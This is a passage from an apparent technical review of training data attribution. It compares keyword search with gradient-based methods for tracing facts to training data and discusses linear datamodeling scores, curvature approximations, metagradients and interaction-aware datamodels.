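Fact tracing is the clearest case of two metrics ranking attribution methods differently. Keyword search beat methods that use the model's internals at finding documents that state a fact, but it did much worse in experiments that removed the retrieved documents or trained the model on them again. This suggests that supporting a claim is different from causing a model to make it. The evidence mostly agrees, though some of the best-known results are weaker evidence than they seem.

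### A benchmark of newly learned facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, wanted a test in which they would know where a model had learned each fact. They looked for facts that mT5, a multilingual language model that can fill blanks in a sentence, didn't know. Then they fine-tuned it on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts each sentence states. They reasoned that if the model could answer a question only after fine-tuning, it must have learned the answer from the sentences that state it. Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, treats those sentences as the correct answers.

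Computing gradients for every example would have taken too much compute, so the methods ranked a shortlist for each question. Each shortlist contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 entirely random ones. Using a shortlist can raise but not lower the scores of the gradient and representation methods, because it leaves out most of the wrong sentences that might have outranked the correct ones. BM25 scores the same as it would on the full set.

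BM25 still scored highest, with an MRR of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for representation similarity and 0.49 for the cosine version of TracIn. TracIn improved to 0.62 when the researchers computed it on checkpoints from mT5's original training, before the fine-tuning that taught the model the answers. That is odd for a method meant to find the examples a model learned from, and it suggests that the benchmark measures similarity at least as much as causal influence.

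Akyürek and colleagues suspected saturation, meaning that a model has almost no gradient left for facts it already predicts with confidence. They also pointed out that mT5 had seen similar sentences in its original training, so the influence on one answer may be spread thinly over many texts. BM25 benefits because the questions and the Wikipedia sentences mostly use the same names.

A second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, is meant to control for all of this. It uses 5,000 invented entities with four spellings each, so a question might ask about "entity-4" when the training sentence has "IV-entity". The order reversed, with TracIn at a perfect MRR of 1.00, representation similarity at 0.996 and BM25 at 0.88. BM25 also scored higher than it had on the real facts, so the order reversed because the other two improved more. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because representation similarity also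 improved a great deal and it uses no gradients.

An earlier version of the paper, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), tests saturation more directly. On the fine-tuned model, TracIn's MRR was almost the same for facts learned in fine-tuning (0.295) as for facts the model had already learned in pretraining (0.292), though the researchers took this as confirmation of saturation.

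The same preprint raises an objection that later became central. A model might infer a fact or pick it up from a correlation, and a method gets no credit on the benchmark for finding the documents responsible. Akyürek and colleagues inspected the errors and concluded that most were real mistakes. The retrieved passages often expressed the right relation, such as place of birth, but about the wrong person and place.

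### Removing the evidence

The benchmark assumes that the model learned each fact from the sentences that state it. Park and colleagues tested that assumption by removing those sentences from the training data. They first repeated the comparison on a smaller mT5 with 300 million parameters and got MRRs of 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. Then they chose 50 facts the model had learned in fine-tuning and fine-tuned the original model again on three reduced training sets. They averaged the results over eight models.

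| What they removed | Examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| Every example labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The model answered none of these questions correctly before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. When fine-tuned without the sentences that the benchmark counts as correct, it still answered about 88%, so it mostly learned the answers from something other than those sentences.

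TRAK and BM25 picked almost the same number of examples, so quantity doesn't explain the gap between them. But the experiment includes no run with randomly removed examples, and the 50 facts are ones that a fine-tuned model happened to get right, so some of the 10% and 12% may be ordinary variation between runs. Park and colleagues also measured accuracy only on those 50 facts. TRAK may have found examples that teach a whole type of answer, such as how to complete a sentence about nationality, and removing them could have lowered accuracy on many other facts too. That would still be a real effect on the model, but a less specific one than teaching it a particular fact.

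Park and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn a fact that no remaining sentence states. It might combine two other facts, inferring that the largest pyramid is in Egypt because the pyramid is in Giza and Giza is in Egypt. Or it might copy a pattern of wording, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria Bulgarian helps it call a person from Korea Korean. They also acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, but doubt that errors alone could produce such a large difference.

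They conclude that TRAK's low MRR is a fault of the benchmark, and they distinguish fact tracing from "behavior tracing", the search for the data that caused an output. Their conclusion is fair if the goal is to explain the model. But a journalist checking a claim about Korea has no use for a sentence about Bulgaria, so BM25's ranking is better for that purpose. The mistake is using the same labels to evaluate both tasks. Jiao and colleagues found the same pattern with planted false facts on a redesigned benchmark, where removing the attribution methods' top ten examples for each entity reduced false answers more than removing the baselines' top ten.

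A similar split appears with images. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. For each of 100 target pairs, they removed 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The similarity between the target picture and its caption fell by 0.36 when they removed the pairs TRAK ranked highest, but by only 0.11 when they removed the target's nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. In one case, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, like the target. TRAK's top-ranked pairs instead had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals", whether or not the animals were giraffes. The target's caption didn't mention giraffes either, so the model had to match the picture to that phrase.

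### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Large models learn most of their facts in pretraining, on far more varied text. Chang and colleagues therefore pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, and traced 5,415 facts. They searched both the labelled Wikipedia sentences and all of C4, the model's entire training set. The table gives tail-patch scores in percentage points of probability.

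| Ranking | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | correct by definition | +0.52 | no labels | no labels |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

On C4, BM25 put a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on one retrieved by BM25. On the Wikipedia sentences, those retrieved by TrackStar had a larger effect than the labelled ones.

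TrackStar's lead over BM25 is just as wide for the first result alone, where BM25 scored +0.81, the labelled sentences +0.89 and TrackStar +1.90. Weaker results further down BM25's top ten therefore don't explain the gap, even though facts have so few labelled sentences that most of those ten can't be right. TrackStar's lead also held when the questions were reworded in two ways.

Older methods do much worse when they have to search more text. TRAK had an MRR of 0.40 when Chang and colleagues repeated the earlier kind of test, with about 300 wrong candidates per fact. Against all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001 and its tail-patch score was slightly negative. They attribute most of this failure to how TRAK handles texts of many tokens and to its lack of normalisation. TRAK picked the most damaging examples in Park and colleagues' experiment but found nothing useful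 here, so only some gradient methods find the examples that influence the model.

The labels also favor BM25 somewhat. Chang and colleagues counted a sentence in a supporting abstract as stating the fact if it contained a known name for each of the two entities. They had found that stricter labels missed many good sentences, and they acknowledge that their rule has a slight bias towards word matching.

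### What the influential documents contain

Chang and colleagues then looked at the passages TrackStar retrieved from C4. For moderately common facts, whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten retrieved passages state the fact, and another 40% share at least part of a name with it. The examples suggest several ways a passage could affect an answer without supporting it.

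Some passages may just make the answer more likely in general. About 62% of the retrieved passages contain at least part of the answer's name. For instance, when the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice that repeated the word "English" over and over.

Partial matches are most common for rare facts. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. The top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the second is a fan's comment on a song by an Ethiopian singer with the same first name. Chang and colleagues think the model may be guessing from the link between a name and a country.

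Other passages supply one step of an inference. Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language is Dutch, and TrackStar's first result for this fact states that he was born in Amsterdam. Still others share only the form of the sentence. The top result for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" is a passage about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. Akyürek and colleagues had dismissed passages like this, which have the same relation but different names, as errors.

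The share of supporting passages falls again for the most common facts, those that occur at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues put this down partly to faulty questions, such as one about the location of a place called "City", and partly to saturation. The model presumably learned early on that Munich is in Germany, so passages stating this now produce little gradient. For the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top result is a passage about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

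Some results are noise. For example, the first passage returned for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded is a page about a comics podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that many small similarities in long or repetitive texts add up to a high score.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found even fewer direct statements in a smaller model trained on Wikipedia. They used K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. But 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A high score is only an estimate of influence, so the top-scoring passages mix the model's real sources with the method's mistakes. Nobody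 has retrained Chang and colleagues' model without the Gerlaw City passage to see whether it matters.

Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training. They infer that better models rely more on documents that state the facts. That may be so, but the MRR would also rise if larger models merely had gradients that made the true sources easier to find. Even at 8 billion parameters, the scores of the labelled sentences show that stating a fact is still quite different from influencing the model's prediction of it.

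### Are the supporting documents really unimportant?

The tail-patch results can't establish that models learn facts mainly from documents that don't state them. The test takes much the same training step that TrackStar's scores approximate, so TrackStar could do well on it whether or not the documents it retrieves mattered during the original training.

Chang and colleagues' results for known and unknown facts show how much this could matter:

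| Tail-patch score, Wikipedia | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

Every method has more room to raise the probability of an answer the model gets wrong, but the labelled sentences gain the most. They have less than half of TrackStar's effect on facts the model knows, but more than three quarters on facts it doesn't. A plain statement of a fact therefore works fairly well when the model still has something to learn, and does little afterwards. We would expect this pattern if such statements had taught the model the facts it knows, so their low overall score is only weak evidence that they were unimportant during training.

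Park and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they fine-tuned the model again without the removed examples. However, mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen the 50 facts before fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues warn that an answer the model gets wrong may still be "close to the surface", and that fine-tuning may then need to contribute very little. If so, the model could still recall the facts without the labelled examples because it had learned them from similar sentences in the pretraining data, which neither TRAK nor BM25 searched. The examples TRAK picked may have taught the model to produce facts it only partly knew.

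Training without the relevant text from the start closes that gap. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all of Wikipedia and a second on a filtered copy. For every fact the first model had learned, they removed all sentences that mention both of its entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed sentences that mention it without the other. This filter removes far more than the sentences that state the fact, yet accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. On a second corpus of openly licensed text, it fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8%.

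The net change is small because gains offset many of the losses. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, roughly 40%. The filtered model must also have gotten about 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced competition between answers. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, Prague can become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance. The results are consistent with many facts depending on text about their entities and many others being guessable without it.

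Two other studies removed text in stages and got compatible results. One of them, *Rewriting History* (2025), looked at facts that a model learned between two checkpoints and changed the training data used in between. Removing the documents that mention both entities in a fact made the model learn fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Removing all documents that mention either entity stopped the model from learning the facts at all. So the model learned the facts from documents about the people and places involved, including some that could not state the fact.

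*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that the narrower filter failed similarly in Persian. The model still got many facts right in Persian after every Persian sentence containing both the subject and the object was removed. It got some of these facts wrong in English, so they probably had not carried over from English. Unlike Park and colleagues' study, this one includes a control, in which removing a similar amount of other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

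Incomplete labels remain a partial explanation. A filter that matches names sentence by sentence will miss "She was born there two years later", and Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of alternative names don't catch everything. Labels can also mark correct answers as wrong. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model had answered incorrectly according to the benchmark and found supporting passages for 28.5% of the "wrong" answers. Many of these answers were correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the benchmark lists him as a comedian, and he is both. But missed sentences would have to be very common to explain why the broad filters had so little effect, and they wouldn't explain why TRAK's selections mattered three times as much as BM25's.

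Sindlinger and colleagues also show that BM25's advantage depends on how they scored the query. They scored each training sentence by its influence on a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus its influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The shared words cancel, so BM25 searches only for "France". It then did worse than the best gradient method, TrackStar, at finding sentences with both entities from the true statement, though TrackStar's precision in the top ten was only 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 improved substantially when they scored the true statement alone.

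### When many documents repeat the fact

Repetition can also make a supporting document look unimportant in a test that removes one document at a time, as with the duplicates A and A′ in the earlier example. Park and colleagues avoided this within their fine-tuning set by removing all the labelled examples for a fact at once, more than 200 per fact on average.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, measured the effect of repetition and similarity on image generators. They trained about 20 small models on overlapping parts of a dataset and averaged their predictions to produce each image. They erased a training image's influence exactly by dropping every model trained on it and generating the picture again from the same random noise. With a few hundred training images, the one most similar to the output was usually among those whose removal changed the result most. With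 8,192 handwritten digits, they could remove a training digit that closely resembled the output without visibly changing the result.

In the extreme case, no single source makes a difference. Dai and Gifford divided about 60,000 black-and-white images of digits into 190 groups and generated 3,731 new images. Fourteen of the new images stayed the same in every pixel no matter which group was removed. A similarity search would still return a plausible source for each of the 14, while a perfect leave-one-out method would give every group a score of zero.

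## Why do second-order methods and datamodels predict retrained models best?

LDS measures how well a method predicts the behaviour of retrained models, and it ranks methods differently than fact tracing does. In 2023, Park and colleagues used it to compare the main methods on image classifiers and on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Datamodels scored highest when they had enough training runs, and TRAK came close with about a hundredth of the compute. TracIn, gradient cosine and representation similarity scored far lower. Influence functions, the oldest second-order method, also scored far lower, so a curvature correction was not enough by itself to predict retrained models well.

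Part of the datamodels' lead comes from how the metric is defined. Curvature matters because the rest of the training data limits some changes to the model much more than others during retraining. LDS also adds up all of a method's scores, so a method does better if it gets thousands of small effects right.

### The regression and the metric

The earlier formulas for datamodels and LDS look more alike when both use $\tau(q)^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ for the sum of the scores in subset $S_j$. A datamodel finds the scores that minimise

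$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\tau(q)^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(q;\theta^*(S_j))\Big)^2+\lambda\|\tau(q)\|_1$$

and LDS is the rank correlation

$$\rho\Big(\{\tau(q)^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{f(q;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

The datamodel regression and LDS both compare the same forecast with the same outcome. The regression minimises squared error plus a penalty on large scores, whereas LDS measures only how well the forecasts rank the outcomes, using new subsets. With unlimited training runs, no penalty and subsets of the same size, the regression would find the scores whose sums have the highest possible Pearson correlation with the outcomes. No other fixed list of scores could then achieve a higher LDS, except through the small difference between Pearson and rank correlation.

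In practice, datamodels aren't guaranteed to predict best. For CIFAR-10, the regression has to estimate 50,000 weights from a limited number of noisy training runs. It also works only if the model's behaviour is roughly the sum of separate effects from individual training examples.

TRAK has some of the same advantage. Its last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, so the smallest ones become zero. Park and colleagues try several values for that amount and keep the one with the highest LDS on models they have already trained.

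For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the rank correlation between each method's scores and the datamodel weights was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.19 for TRAK with 20, 0.03 for influence functions, 0.00 for TracIn and −0.03 for random scores. The comparison covered only the training examples with a nonzero datamodel weight for each query. TRAK agreed best with datamodels, but 0.26 is low for two methods with similar LDS. Very different lists of scores can produce similar sums over half a dataset, so a good LDS is weak evidence that any single score is right.

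### Steep and flat directions

Suppose a model has two parameters and the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first as along the second. Take a query and two training examples with these gradients:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla L(q)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla L(z_1)=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla L(z_2)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

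The plain dot products are 3 for $z_1$ and 1 for $z_2$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the first entry of each gradient by ten and leaves the second unchanged, so the scores become 0.3 and 1, and $z_2$ now ranks first.

Which order is right depends on how long training continues. Start at the minimum, give one example a little extra weight and keep taking gradient steps. Example $z_1$ pulls the first parameter three times as hard as $z_2$ pulls the second. But as the first parameter moves, the other training data pull it back ten times as strongly for the same distance, and it soon stops. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, an example with gradient $g$ along a parameter with curvature $h$ has shifted that parameter, per unit of extra weight, by

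$$\frac{g}{h}\left(1-(1-\eta h)^{T}\right)$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, the effects on the query are:

| Steps | Effect of $z_1$ | Effect of $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.298 | 0.302 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 1.00 |

After one step, the effects have a ratio of 3 to 1, as the dot products predict. The order reverses at the seventh step, and the effects converge to the influence-function scores as training continues indefinitely. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that Grad-Dot's early advantage faded as they trained their models further.

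Damping can undo the correction. Adding a constant $\lambda$ to both curvatures gives scores of $3/(10+\lambda)$ and $1/(1+\lambda)$, which are equal at $\lambda=3.5$. Above that value, $z_1$ ranks first again. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual fixes for an unusable Hessian also make the method estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect. Damping, for example, is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the current parameters.

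A method can therefore use a curvature matrix and still behave like plain gradient similarity. For example, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, estimated curvature from a sample of gradients that were almost at right angles to one another. In directions the sample didn't cover, the damped inverse only multiplied the gradient by a constant. The query's gradient before and after the correction had an alignment of 0.987, where 1 means no change of direction.

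### Do better curvature estimates give better forecasts?

The poor results for influence functions in 2023 are puzzling because TRAK's formula for a single model is almost the same. The training loss can be written as $L=\log(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is TRAK's behaviour measure, so $-\nabla L=(1-p)\nabla f$, which is the last part of TRAK's formula. The formula's middle matrix is close to the Gauss–Newton matrix, and Park and colleagues note that they could have derived their score as an influence function. The large gap in LDS must then come from the random projection, the averaging over models and the removal of small scores.

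Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested curvature more directly in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so they could compute the full Hessian. Then they introduced the usual simplifications one at a time and measured LDS after each. For every setting, they trained about 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data.

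The full Hessian generally gave the best forecasts, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For networks with eight layers, the table shows how much of the total LDS lost between the full Hessian and K-FAC came from each simplification.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
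| Treat each layer separately | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factor each layer's matrix (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Drop the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out a term that depends on the model's remaining prediction errors. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), these errors are still large, and omitting the term removes most of the LDS, although the omission accounts for less than 4% of the error in the curvature estimate. After 1,000 epochs, the omission hardly matters. A curvature estimate can therefore be close to the true Hessian overall and still miss the part that matters for attribution.

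Hong and colleagues blame most of the lost attribution quality on K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which set how strongly it rescales each direction. In their tables, however, the eigenvalue errors account for at most 46% of the lost LDS. The differences between methods also shrank as training approached convergence. Deeper networks had lower LDS with every method, but the study tested only tiny networks, and it didn't include convolutional networks or transformers, the architecture of modern language models. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and discarded very small eigenvalues without checking how the cutoff affected the results.

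*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* addresses the same problem at a more practical scale. A simple way to multiply a gradient by $H^{-1}$ is to start with a guess and correct it repeatedly, which is called a Neumann series. In the two-parameter example, this produces the numbers in the table of training steps. After one step, it gives a multiple of the plain gradient, and it needs many more steps to get the flat direction right. The paper's method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction so that steep and flat directions converge at a similar speed. It takes fewer steps than the plain series and gets closer to the right answer than EK-FAC alone. The researchers report that the greater accuracy can significantly improve attribution.

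Other researchers have found little benefit from more elaborate curvature estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from the eigenvalue correction in their language models and used K-FAC without it. But they judged methods by whether the retrieved sentences had a particular property, not by how well the scores predicted retraining. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reviews work in which plain gradient products often gave the same ranking as true influence, and in which the inverse Hessian sometimes added more error than it removed. It also cites a simplified method without curvature matrices that matched or beat EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model and ran 20 times faster. That method looked for training data behind a general concept instead of a single output, so its results are little evidence about LDS. These findings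 are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues if curvature helps only when it is estimated well and otherwise does harm.

A curvature correction might also help by giving some parameters more weight than others, which has little to do with simulating retraining. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) point out this effect of multiplying by the inverse Hessian in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on paintings, divided the trained parameters into 128 groups, and computed LDS from the gradients of one group at a time. Some groups predicted retraining fairly well, while others, mostly in the shallower blocks, contributed very little. The researchers then learned a weight for each group directly, provisionally treating the top results of an existing attribution method as correct, and LDS improved. Some of the advantage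 of second-order methods may therefore come from playing down uninformative parameters, which a much simpler weighting could also do.

### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions describe a minimum that large networks never quite reach. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, avoids that assumption by following the training run itself. Give every training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in ordinary training, and treat the model's final behaviour as a function of all the weights. Its derivative, the metagradient, takes account of every training step:

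$$\tau_i(q)=\frac{\partial f(q;\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=(1,\dots,1)}$$

The forecast for a reduced training set is then the original behaviour minus the scores of the removed examples. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing one metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model. Each metagradient gives forecasts for every possible subset, but only for one query, so the paper uses sketching, a form of compression, to handle many queries together.

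When about 1% of the training data was left out, *MAGIC* had an LDS close to 1.0, while the baselines scored below 0.4. *MAGIC* also predicted the actual loss on the query almost exactly, which a high LDS doesn't require. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence functions' predictions for deleted groups had a high rank correlation with the actual effects but could be far off on their size.

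*MAGIC* shows that when little of the training set is removed, adding up separate scores for each example can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly. The older methods' low LDS in that setting must therefore come from poor estimates of those scores. *MAGIC* has an advantage, though, because it computes its derivative for a single run with the random choices held fixed, so noise between runs doesn't limit its LDS. Its result also can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' figures, which come from random halves of the data. *MAGIC*'s LDS was lower when 20% of the data was removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full training set and the true effects aren't linear.

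### Ten large effects and thousands of small ones

Suppose ten training examples each raise the model's output by 1. Another 9,990 have effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The effects add up, and each example is in a given subset with probability one half.

An example with effect $a$ then adds $a^2/4$ to the variance of the output across subsets. The ten large effects contribute $10/4=2.5$, and the small ones together contribute $9{,}990\times0.01/4\approx25$. Now compare two methods. The first is exact on the ten large effects and gives every other example a score of zero. The second is exact on the 9,990 small effects and gives the ten large ones a score of zero. Their correlations with the true output are

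$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5}{27.5}}\approx0.30\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{25}{27.5}}\approx0.95$$

The second method scores much higher even though it misses all ten of the most important examples. The first method does better on a removal test, where removing its top ten examples lowers the output by 10. The second method's top ten have the largest of the small effects, and if these effects follow a normal distribution, removing those examples lowers the output by only about 3.4.

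The example depends on the size of the small effects. If their standard deviation were about 0.03 instead of 0.1, the two groups would contribute equally to the variance, and both methods would have a correlation of 0.71. With even smaller effects, finding the top ten would also give the higher LDS.

Errors in small scores can be just as harmful. Suppose a method scores the ten large effects exactly right but gives the other 9,990 examples, which have no effect, random scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its top ten are almost certainly correct, but its correlation with the output is only 0.30 because the thousands of small errors outweigh the ten correct scores. Moving every score towards zero by 0.4 removes nearly all of the noise and raises the correlation to almost 1. TRAK's last step shrinks scores in the same way, which explains why it can help so much on LDS. Park and colleagues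 added it because earlier work on datamodels had found that a prediction often depends on only a few training examples. The step changes almost nothing in a removal test because it keeps the top examples in the same order.

### How much does LDS depend on the trained model?

Representation similarity does badly on LDS in Park and colleagues' comparison, but a similarity score can do well if it reflects how training combines the examples. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents such a score for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For a finite training set, the best possible way to remove the noise has an exact formula. It is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to be the clean version of the noisy image.

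Zhao and colleagues use a version of this formula that compares small patches instead of whole images, and they take the weights as attribution scores. Although they never use the trained model, they report LDS close to that of gradient methods and well above that of earlier methods without model access. Unlike ordinary similarity scores, the weights for each generated patch add up to 1 across all training patches, so the credit is divided among near-duplicates, which may help explain the result.

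Gradient methods can also get a positive LDS when their scores are computed on untrained models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed scores on randomly initialised models and compared them with the outputs of trained ones. The experiment covered logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and a larger network on images of cats and dogs. TRAK's LDS was well above zero and rose as the researchers averaged over more untrained models. Influence functions and TracIn also scored above zero, but lower than TRAK.

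Logistic regression shows how this is possible. The gradient for an example is its input multiplied by the prediction error. In an untrained model, the gradients of two similar images therefore tend to point the same way if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. The dot product of the gradients already reflects both image similarity and label agreement, which gives some information about how the examples will affect each other in training.

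The result was similar for GPT-2, a small language model. TRAK had an LDS of 0.182 with the original model and 0.161 with the version fine-tuned on the data in question. The difference is too small to recommend the original model, especially as a separately trained GPT-2 scored 0.169 in the same study. But fine-tuning wasn't necessary to get a score at this level.

Architecture mattered more. The next table shows how well TRAK scores computed on a substitute model predicted the behaviour of ResNet-9, the cat-and-dog classifier, as measured by LDS.

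| Substitute model | Size relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |

As a substitute for the target model, a related network with 1.5% of the parameters did twice as well as ResNet-18, a much bigger network with a different design. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. The researchers note that LDS, like a datamodel, describes a training procedure rather than a single trained model, which may put methods that follow one training run, such as TracIn, at a disadvantage.

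### Settings that change the score

LDS also varies a lot with a method's settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of the main gradient and second-order methods on two image classifiers and GPT-2 in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. A change that large could easily change how methods rank. The best settings also differed between datasets. Attribution scores computed from the model after five epochs had the highest LDS on handwritten digits but did poorly on the cat-and-dog images.

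Settings also affect one another. Park and colleagues found that TRAK sometimes got worse when the random projection kept more dimensions, even though a larger projection preserves more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to TRAK's default of zero damping. With more dimensions, the matrix that TRAK inverts gets closer to having no inverse, which amplifies small errors in the gradients. Once they added enough damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS.

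It is also still unexplained why, in some settings, scores from later in training had a lower LDS than scores from earlier in training. Park and colleagues had seen the opposite on CIFAR-10, where TRAK's LDS rose from 0.100 after one epoch to 0.308 after 25.

Tuning a method by its LDS requires many retrained models, which is exactly the expense that gradient methods are supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose the damping $\lambda$ from the trained model alone. They use the matrix $F$, the average product of each training gradient with itself, and compute

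$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},\qquad t_k=\nabla f(q)^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,\nabla f(q)$$

The value of $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and they choose the damping that brings its average over a set of queries closest to 0.5. In six experiments, the resulting LDS was much better than without damping and often close to the best possible. The theory behind $\xi$ explains why some damping helps, under assumptions that they admit don't always hold. The target of 0.5 comes from experience, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well.

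### What a sum of scores can't express

Even perfect attribution scores have limited accuracy under LDS because the forecast is always a sum of scores, as the example of documents A and A′ showed. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that a fixed list of scores from any method predicts the same effect for an example regardless of what else is in the training set.

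Their alternative is a datamodel that adds up products instead of single scores. If $z_j$ is 1 when group $j$ is in the training set and 0 when it isn't, the simplest version predicts

$$\hat f=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j}\left(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j\right)$$

For two duplicates, "A or A′" is $1-(1-a)(1-a')$, which needs only two products. A related form, the tensor train, links the groups in a chain. Both can represent interactions among many groups without storing a separate number for every combination.

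Heidari and colleagues tested this on transformers trained from scratch to do chains of additions. They divided the training data into 24 groups. Each question required two particular relations (such as "add 4"), and three interchangeable groups taught each relation. They trained models on random subsets, fitted several kinds of datamodel to 1,024 of the results, and tested their predictions on 256 new subsets.

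Suppose the model succeeds whenever it has at least one group for each relation and fails otherwise. If each group is present with probability one half, the best possible sum of scores explains 40% of the variance in the outcome, leaving an error of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means no better than always guessing the average. The linear datamodel's measured error was 0.669, not far above this minimum. The last column of the table below shows the error in predicting what happens when all three groups for one relation are missing.

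| Datamodel | Error on random subsets | Error after removing a whole relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Interactions of two groups | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Interactions of three groups | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Interactions of three groups, with few terms | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

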